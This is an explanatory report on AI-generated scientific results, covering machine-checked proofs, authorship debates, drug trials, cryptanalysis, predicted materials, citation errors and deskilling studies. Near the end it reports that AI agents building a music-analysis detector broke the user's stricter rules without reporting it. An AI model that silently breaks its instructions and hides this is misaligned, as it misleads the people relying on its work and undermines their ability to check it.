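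Some theorems are awkward to formalise because they rely on facts that people consider too obvious to prove. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a short proof about computing with random choices. One step relies on the fact that a computer can quickly combine the results of several fast calculations. He had not mentioned this fact in an earlier explanation of the proof, but a Lean proof has to show it in detail for a Turing machine, a basic mathematical model of a computer. He meant this example to explain why one of OpenAI's theorems, on whether randomness helps computers with little memory, had no Lean proof. OpenAI had supplied one by the time he published the post, nine days after the release.

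Understanding the proofs took longer than checking them. Complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean certificate, but she found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". In early messages to Aaronson, she described irrelevant citations and a strange recursive construction. She then spent almost all her time working through the proof with several colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and within about three weeks she was giving two-hour talks on it.

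Three weeks is fast for such a difficult proof, but the work required some of the world's leading specialists on the subject. Few of the other 371 problems can have had that much attention, and more results kept arriving during those weeks. Ravi argues that human understanding is likely to become the bottleneck because far more investment goes into producing and formally checking results than into making them understandable.

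Companies can reduce the burden by explaining their results before release. Anthropic did this with two algorithms that beat records that had stood for several decades, one of them for finding shortest routes in a network. Its model supplied the crucial idea, and the company paid two researchers, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write a version that people could follow. Aaronson saw drawbacks in both companies' approaches, because OpenAI's approach sets off a race to explain messy proofs, often for little credit, while Anthropic's lets a private company choose which mathematicians present its discoveries.

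### Machine-checking the old proofs

AI systems have also formalised older proofs written by people. Fermat's Last Theorem states that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, but nobody had a complete computer-checked version until September 2026. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

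A larger project followed in October, on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many authors, more than any one person is likely to check. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days.

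The work exposed many errors in the published arguments that human checkers had missed. Most were minor, and the theorem was still right. Mathematics does not have a replication crisis like psychology's, but Fortnow had pointed out that it has long, specialised proofs and few referees able and willing to go through them carefully. These formalisations reduce the old backlog of proofs still to be properly checked.

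They also help with future checks, because a formal proof can rely only on theorems that somebody has already formalised. Once the classification is in Lean, a later proof can cite it in one line. Formalisation is a complementary investment, like rewiring a factory, but AI can apparently do it in weeks.

### The medallists' objection

In the declaration that Tao published on 11 September 2026, the Fields medallists complained about AI companies and argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Machine checking does not resolve this complaint.

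Their reasoning depends on how mathematics used to work. Famous problems went unsolved until someone had a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea, and it eventually reached textbooks and students. Supervisors also choose problems partly to develop their students' skills. If an AI system produces the answer directly, it may do so without the new insight, the discussion or the training. The medallists feared that mass production of "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complained about rushed announcements and missing credit for earlier work.

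Similarly, in Achim's model of peer review, an ambitious paper stops being a sign of quality once such papers are easy to write. The view of mathematics behind the declaration is older than AI. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding".

Timothy Gowers, who has a Fields Medal, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, explains that some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to understand. He did not want to tell the first group, which includes him, that their attitude was wrong. His own experience supports part of the declaration, though. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered patterns in the differences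 between successive powers, and he understood that topic much better when he later met it in class.

In one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. On his view, building on machine-checked proofs extends an existing habit. His argument is good for any single theorem but weaker for a whole field, because mathematicians who rely on the classification can at least ask somebody who knows each part.

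Fortnow gives reasons to doubt that human proofs were ever as clear as the complaint implies. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls that as a student in 1985 he spent many hours on an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his supervisor asked for the intuition instead, and he had none. He had done a proof checker's job and gained little understanding from it. He only really understood the result years later, after helping to write a different proof. He never fully understood some other landmark theorems, and relied on colleagues who he hoped had read the proofs. He adds that readers who get stuck can now ask an AI system for help.

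People also disagree about who should change. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, accepted that mathematics is about understanding but noted that universities and journals have for decades rewarded people for producing papers. He found it strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that aiming AI at famous problems is not itself harmful, and that anyone with access to the models, not just an AI company, can now do it. Aaronson endorsed the declaration but thinks mathematicians cannot reasonably ask others to leave open problems alone.

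Much depends on whether AI will also take over choosing questions and definitions. In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra imagine a machine, built in 1965, that could tell whether any given problem has a fast algorithm. Researchers would still have asked why only some problems have one, and the theory that explains the pattern would still have been a great achievement. They expect people to keep a central role in such work. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, is less sure. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he predicted in July that within a few years AI would become superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proofs.

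If Tsimerman is right, human understanding of mathematics will matter mainly to people who value it for itself or want to keep some control over what AI systems do. Aaronson gives control as his reason for wanting to keep human understanding at the centre of the field.

### Who counts as the author

Readers used to be able to assume that a proof's author understood it and would answer for mistakes. With an AI-generated proof, different people may fill these two roles, or nobody may. Aaronson says his colleagues now argue about questions such as whether someone can claim credit for a proof they understand and can defend but played no part in finding. In some papers he has seen, the human authors credit GPT-6 with the entire main result but take responsibility for it themselves.

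The Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics, reserves credit for humans. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it by June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. According to a University of Edinburgh summary, the declaration contains advice for mathematicians, organisations and governments. Its signatories also ask companies to meet the same standards as academic researchers. The advice to policymakers includes "Don't believe the hype" and a call for public computing facilities as an alternative to the companies' own, The Next Web reported.

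Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Hexagon, however, lists Anthropic as the author of the 3-SAT paper. Quanta also found that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

Listing a model as the author shows readers where a proof came from, but a model cannot take responsibility for a mistake as a person can. Naming only humans hides the proof's origin if they just typed in the question. Disclosing who found the proof and who can explain it would be more useful to readers than a rule about author names. Hexagon already does some of this with separate labels for AI-generated text and human understanding.

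### New rules for conferences and hiring

STOC, the theoretical computer science conference where authors tested Google's error-finding tool, has tried to make authors show that they understand their papers. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

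STOC's previous two editions drew about 800 submissions each. Its public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026, just over twice as many. The limit of five, like arXiv's monthly limit, restrains a few very prolific authors but doesn't prevent a general rise in submissions.

The videos address the problem more directly, but an author could read out an explanation that an AI system wrote. Reviewers would learn more by asking questions, but half an hour with an author of each paper would add up to more than 800 hours. Making authors' names public may discourage careless submissions, but it could also lead reviewers to favour well-known authors, a danger Kusumegi and colleagues warned about.

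Employers can question candidates about their work because they interview far fewer people. A group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Fortnow discussed the proposal in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). The proposal would remove most of the reward for producing many papers with AI, so it addresses the incentives that Doğan criticised. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) records one early-career mathematician's view that using AI to "crank out papers" during a doctorate is a good way to learn nothing. Committees that tested understanding would give students a reason not to work that way.

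Kothari, Meka and Raghavendra propose that conferences add a separate track for papers of under about ten pages that introduce definitions, questions or explanatory theories. Authors would supply a Lean certificate in place of the proofs, and reviewers would judge only the ideas, ignoring how hard the proofs were. Reviewers would no longer have to check proofs, as Fortnow predicted in 2025. They would still have to judge importance, which AI models have done poorly and human committees often disagree about.

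### Formal proof outside mathematics

A machine could check the logic and arithmetic in a chemist's or doctor's argument from data to conclusion, even though the finding itself cannot be proved from axioms. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, built a system to do this. An AI agent proposes a mathematical model, lists every assumption it needs, and writes a Lean proof that the conclusion follows. Lean checks the proof. A scientist reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and sends the work back if any of them is unreasonable.

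In one test, ten black balls have been drawn from a box of 50, and the agent must predict the colour of the next ball. The agent is told that the share of black balls in similar boxes averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The answer depends on assumptions the question does not state. If the 0.1 describes the process that filled the boxes, a standard model gives an 84% chance that the next ball is black. If it describes the boxes' actual contents, the same type of model gives 82%. Lean could be used to confirm either calculation, but not to decide which interpretation of the 0.1 is right.

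Medvedev and colleagues set four such tasks for two agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. Both agents answered all four correctly, and Lean accepted their proofs. The table gives the range across the two agents.

| Task | Lines in the full proof | Lines that a person read | Rounds of human review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predict the colour of the next ball | 289–363 | 23–24 | 2 |
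| Estimate the fish in a lake | 207–428 | 39–97 | 2–6 |
| Decide when to salt heating water | 273–329 | 27–41 | 5 |
| Predict how coffee cools | 115–273 | 16–25 | 1–4 |

Across the eight runs, people read about 13% of the lines. This figure overstates how much effort they saved, because they usually reviewed the work more than once and the lines they read were the ones that needed judgement. Those lines were also in Lean code, which few scientists can read. The tasks were small, and the experiment did not measure how often a reviewer would approve a bad assumption, which is the main risk of the method.

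A deeper limit is that Lean deduces consequences from assumptions, while scientists usually argue from observations to a general theory. Medvedev and colleagues accept that no amount of data can prove a theory deductively. Scientists have to add assumptions, such as a probability model, that come from knowledge of the subject. In the paper's example, 40 plus 40 can make 100 at a gym because the bar has a weight too, and a checker that isn't given this fact cannot detect that it is missing.

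A formal proof of the statistics would not have exposed the false links between genes and diseases in Tranchero's study, because a correct calculation on real data can still give a false positive. A list of assumptions might have helped by showing companies that their plans depended on the gene actually causing the disease.

Formal proof is likely to be most useful where long chains of calculation rest on a few well-tested assumptions, as in parts of physics and engineering. Medvedev and colleagues suggest that experts could certify common assumptions and store them in databases, so that scientists would not have to approve the same ones repeatedly. In medicine, the most important assumption is often that a treatment will work in people as it did in the laboratory, and only a trial can test that.

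## Cases of results used before and after testing

A company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trial results, and standards bodies review a new encryption method before they recommend it. But nobody has to pass a test before announcing a new material or posting an economics paper online. Unsafe use of results should therefore be rarer in fields where testing is compulsory, even if the results are no more reliable to begin with.

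### A drug in its final trials

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of Phase 3 in July, and the first patient received a dose on 9 September. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

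| Phase | Usual number of people | What the trial checks | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Whether the drug is safe and how the body handles it | Finished |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Which dose to use and whether there are signs of benefit | 71 patients for 12 weeks |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with a placebo or existing treatment | Began in 2026 |

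In Phase 2, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 mL. Several patients had liver injuries, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*. Only 18 patients took the 60 mg daily dose, and 17 took the placebo. The trial's 2025 report in *Nature Medicine* gives overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 mL for the drug and −116 to 76 mL for the placebo. The 60 mg daily dose also had the best result of three dosing schedules, and the best result from several small groups tends to overstate a drug's effect.

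An earlier drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, shows why Phase 3 is necessary. In a 12-week trial with 23 patients, those on the drug gained a little lung function and those on a placebo lost some. Two Phase 3 trials then enrolled 1,306 patients, but in 2021 the companies stopped both early because the benefits did not justify the risks. Ziritaxestat did not come from generative AI, so failing in Phase 3 after a promising small trial is not unique to AI-generated drugs.

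Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that rentosertib will skip Phase 2b in China. Researchers usually use this larger trial to choose the dose, so skipping it saves time but leaves them more to establish in the final trial.

The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Human testing began around the end of 2021, so by then it will have taken eight or nine years. Insilico has said it needed about 18 months to get from the target to a chosen molecule, so even instant drug design would have saved less than two years.

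More candidate drugs do not make these trials faster. Suppose 1,200 patients a year are willing and eligible to join trials for a disease, and each drug needs 600, so hospitals can fill two trials a year. If AI supplies ten promising drugs instead of two, filling the trials takes five years instead of one, and researchers still have to follow each patient for just as long.

Drug trials can use fewer patients by sharing a placebo group. Ten separate trials, each with 300 patients on a drug and 300 on a placebo, need 6,000 patients. If all ten drugs share one placebo group of 900, the total falls to 3,900, and hospitals can recruit them in just over three years. AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work, so fewer patients spend a year on one that fails.

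Compulsory tests protect people only from the dangers they measure. They did not prevent the unsafe use of human science in the 1980s, when many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. Regulators had approved the drugs, which did suppress the beats. But when researchers later compared two of them with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

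### A signature method that failed before anyone used it

HAWK is a digital signature method, which lets a computer confirm that a message or website is authentic. Its designers built it to resist future quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the nine methods that reached the third round in May 2026. In this case, people claimed that HAWK was secure, and an AI system helped to refute the claim.

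Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a better attack than any published. HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, and the model found such a symmetry.

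The attack roughly halves the key's effective strength. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack, though Anthropic had sent it to them in June. They also already understood the mathematics. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later the same week. Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted the designers' quick response, since people with the right prior knowledge can recognise an outside result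 and act on it quickly.

The result was also easy to check. As a cryptographer explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key within a few hours. Anthropic's other result that day was much harder to verify. It was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, but it would still need far too many steps to run. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Checking this attack therefore took longer than finding it, although the researchers were not specialists and experts might have been quicker.

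AI had already helped with checking in the HAWK competition. In June 2026, four researchers published a possible attack that would have been far more damaging, because the computation it required would have grown so slowly with key length that longer keys could not have protected HAWK. The attack depended on four assumptions they had not tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes trying to build it with two AI models over 48 hours. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 attempts on a version twice the size. He found that one of the assumptions was wrong and published this finding ten days after the original paper.

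NIST's process worked, since no product was using HAWK when it failed. But reviewers had missed the weakness for two years, and HAWK might have become a standard without the attack. A compulsory test keeps unsafe results out of use only if the testers are skilled enough to find the flaws, and AI seems to have made them better at this in this field.

### New materials that were hard to make

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones that could be useful in technology (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*). These were predictions, made by estimating each crystal's energy and comparing it with the energy of other compounds containing the same elements. If no combination of those compounds had lower energy, the crystal should not break down into them. Other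 researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the experienced materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Ten of the stable crystals, picked at random, each had the same basic structure as a compound already in the main database of known crystals. About 11% of the stable entries contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which make them impractical for most purposes.

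The most common problem was disorder. The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and give every atom a fixed place. One predicted crystal puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, but the two metals are so similar that they would almost certainly mix at random in a real furnace. The result would be an ordinary mixture instead of a new ordered crystal.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials from 58 predictions in 17 days. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials were new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Leeman and colleagues attributed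 the errors to neglecting disorder and to unreliable automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns.

The A-Lab team corrected its paper in 2026, more than two years after publication. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. After rechecking the patterns by hand, they stood by 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. The team and its critics disagree partly because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success and the critics do not.

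Microsoft's MatterGen, a later AI system, had a similar problem. In 2025 it proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and researchers reported making a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that it was essentially a compound chemists had described in 1971, with a slightly different ratio of the two metals. The known compound was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers had used to check for novelty, but their software did not detect the match.

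Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of such predictions, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. For each of 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable, they melted the ingredients together and examined what formed. They also reviewed earlier tests, some of which used other ways of choosing compounds.

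| Research group | Predictions tried | What formed |
|---|---:|---|
| Gautier's | 16 | 15 new compounds with the predicted structure |
| Narayan's | 15 | None of the predicted compounds |
| Prein's | 16 | 7 of the targets, 6 of which were apparently already known |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 new compounds with a predicted structure, and a new structure for a fourth whose composition was already on record |

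The success rates range from zero to 94%, so a single figure for how reliable predicted materials are would mean little. Gautier's group searched one family of compounds that chemists understand well, which may explain its success. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose compounds that suited their furnace, and another method might have produced some of the compounds that theirs did not.

Screening that takes little compute could have avoided some of the failures. A separate model estimates how likely a compound's atoms are to mix, using only its chemical formula. It gave the three new compounds a probability of 20% or less, but more than 50% to nine of the ten targets that formed disordered versions of the predicted compounds. It would not have identified the many targets that broke up into several other compounds.

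Most of the mistakes in these cases are not specific to AI. The physics calculations ignored disorder before anyone combined them with machine learning, and people wrote the claims of novelty and approved them for publication. But AI produced far more predictions than chemists could examine. The harm so far seems to be wasted laboratory time, as with the false genetic leads that drug companies pursued. Materials have to pass a physical test before use, even though no regulator requires one, because a manufacturer cannot build a battery from a crystal that nobody can make.

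Wrong database entries can still cause errors in other software. Juelsholt found that one database wrongly lists a tantalum-chromium compound as confirmed by experiment, and developers use that database to train new models.

### A study of AI that MIT disavowed

Economic claims do not face a physical test of that kind. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a large company giving an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. The best scientists gained the most, supposedly because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

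*The Wall Street Journal* and *Nature* covered the paper within weeks. The leading MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it publicly, and other researchers began to cite it as evidence of how AI affects science. It had not passed peer review, and readers could not check the data because the company was anonymous.

In January 2025, a computer scientist who knew about materials research raised doubts with the two economists, who took them to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence" in the data or the findings and asked arXiv to remove the paper. By then, the claims had circulated for about six months.

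This was unsafe uptake of a study about AI, not of AI-generated science, and human researchers have long produced unreliable data to advance their careers. Some of the people who relied on the study were experts in economics, but the person who raised the alarm knew how materials laboratories work. Nobody has shown that the paper caused a bad decision, though companies and officials rarely record which study persuaded them.

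### Citations of work that has failed

People may keep using a result even after a public correction. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) followed papers from psychology, economics and general science journals that three large projects had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate had on average about 150 more citations than those that replicated. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

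Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results. The gap in citations existed before the replications, so it does not show that people prefer findings they know to be wrong. A few very famous papers can also greatly raise an average. But the failed replications seem to have had little effect on citations. In a separate analysis of 98 psychology papers, von Hippel (2022) found that a failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9%, a drop too small to distinguish from no change.

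A retraction is a clearer warning, because the journal withdraws the paper. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction. Some of the others may have cited the paper for a harmless detail, and some were probably written before the retraction, but these reasons are unlikely to explain most of them.

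Retracted trials can affect patients' treatment through the reviews and clinical guidelines that rely on them. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Chang Xu and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and recalculated 3,902 combined analyses that had included them. Removing the retracted trials changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16% of the analyses and reversed the direction of the effect in 8%. Reviews with distorted conclusions had contributed to 157 clinical guidelines. The study did not measure how many patients received worse treatment as a result.

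Nearly all of this happened without AI. Lists of retracted papers are public, so a simple program could check every reference list against them before publication.

### References to papers that do not exist

Language models can produce convincing references, complete with authors and a journal, for papers that nobody wrote. This kind of error was rare before language models. *Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers checked 636 references from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could not find the cited work for 55% of the GPT-3.5 references and 18% of the GPT-4 references.

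In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported at least 100 invented references in papers accepted for the NeurIPS 2025 conference. They were in about 50 (1%) of the 4,841 papers it scanned. Several reviewers had presumably read each of these papers without noticing. The organisers replied, correctly, that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. But an invented reference does show that the authors did not check that part of their paper.

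Organisers of the 2026 ICLR conference screened papers for invented references. Meiklejohn describes how software flagged suspicious references, senior reviewers examined them and the conference's leaders checked them again. Because the software had wrongly flagged some real papers, including ones with translated titles, at least three people looked at every case before the organisers confirmed it. An author could have avoided this work by looking up the reference. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed invention.

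People have also cited papers that don't exist. Hundreds of papers cite "The art of writing a scientific article", a fictional paper that the publisher Elsevier used as an example in its formatting instructions. Those citations accumulated over years of careless copying, while a language model can invent a new reference in seconds.

Invented references are becoming rarer as AI systems search for real sources, but many citations still don't support the claims attached to them. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a half of the citations from current models with web search lead to a real, relevant source that does not support the specific claim. Human authors also make this mistake. Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review of medical papers found errors in about 25% of citations and major errors in about 12%. AI therefore seems to do worse than people,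 although the studies used different definitions and covered different subjects. These errors are harder to detect than invented references because somebody has to read the source, whereas software can do most of the checking for references that don't exist.

### Looking for documented harm

None of these cases documents an injury caused by unchecked AI-generated science. The nearest medical examples involve other uses of AI, such as people acting on unchecked health advice. In 2025, doctors described a man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He spent about three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning.

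A better comparison is a model that Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before independent researchers published a large test. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. This is clear evidence that hospitals used a prediction tool before it had been adequately checked. It does not show that the tool made patients sicker, because doctors could still diagnose sepsis themselves. The model was also much simpler than current AI systems.

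Meiklejohn describes a small case in which he had AI agents study recordings of a rock band. They built a detector meant to recognise when the band was improvising. He described it on a web page and showed it to friends, and it later failed on 44 previously unseen recordings. He started again with stricter rules, but the system broke them without reporting it, and his friends received listening assignments based on the faulty analysis. The only harm was wasted time, but if he had not audited the work himself, nobody else would have had much reason to look for the errors.

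This lack of documented injuries is only weak evidence that unsafe use of AI-generated results is rare. Most of these results are less than two years old, while new medical practices usually take more than a decade to reach patients. Harm is also hard to trace, because a doctor who follows a guideline may not know that one of the studies behind it was wrong.

These selected cases cannot show how often results are used before or after testing. They can show that each is possible and how it happened, but we know about them because somebody checked, so they leave out errors that nobody has found. Famous claims such as GNoME's also attract far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. The NeurIPS figure of 1% is closer to a real rate because it comes from a scan of all the accepted papers, but it covers only one kind of error at one conference and does not measure how often the results were used.

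Researchers could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of AI-generated results that companies, hospitals or other scientists had already acted on, and testing each one thoroughly. If they tested 300 and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 1%. They would need a similar sample of human results to find out whether AI had raised the error rate.

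## Evidence on whether people still learn and understand

Chemists were able to find fault with GNoME's crystals because they had spent years in materials research. Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms learn to judge research by doing it, and people usually learn the same way. If AI systems do the research instead, the next generation of scientists may lack the experience they need to check the results or use them well.

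AI could weaken human expertise in two ways. Experts who stop practising may get worse, which researchers call deskilling. Beginners may never become good, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes as the more awkward problem. The best evidence on both comes from programmers, school students, doctors and board game players.

### Programmers who learned with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

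The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this gap as 17%, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI system's work. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned this skill by making and fixing more errors.

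AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
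| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People in the first and last rows had AI write the code. Those who then asked about it took four or five minutes longer and scored more than twice as well. However, only two people did this, and participants chose how to use the assistant. People curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have learned more anyway. The difference between the two randomised groups is much stronger evidence than the differences within this table.

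Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the harm to learning was not limited to beginning programmers, although all the participants were new to Trio.

In an early version of the trial, about 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and around 25% still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens. A university that wants students to practise without AI would probably need to supervise them too.

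### Answers, hints and borrowed ability

The form of the help also matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, others with one that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving one raised them by 127%.

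The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. Those who had received hints did about as well as those who had never had a chatbot, so the hints prevented the harm but did not produce a lasting gain. The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. In the programming trial, the people with AI did report learning less than the others, so they were at least partly aware of what they had missed.

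Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training. AI let the consultants do data analysis they could not do before, but they could not do it once the AI was gone. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had never had the skill, so they had not lost it. A biologist who uses AI to run an unfamiliar kind of statistical analysis is in a similar position, and would have trouble noticing if the analysis was wrong.

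### Doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but used it only on certain days, which let researchers see how doctors performed without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so if AI caused the fall, even experts can lose some of their skill within months.

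But the study was not randomised, and the patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but a change in workload or season could also have caused it. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, in both periods.

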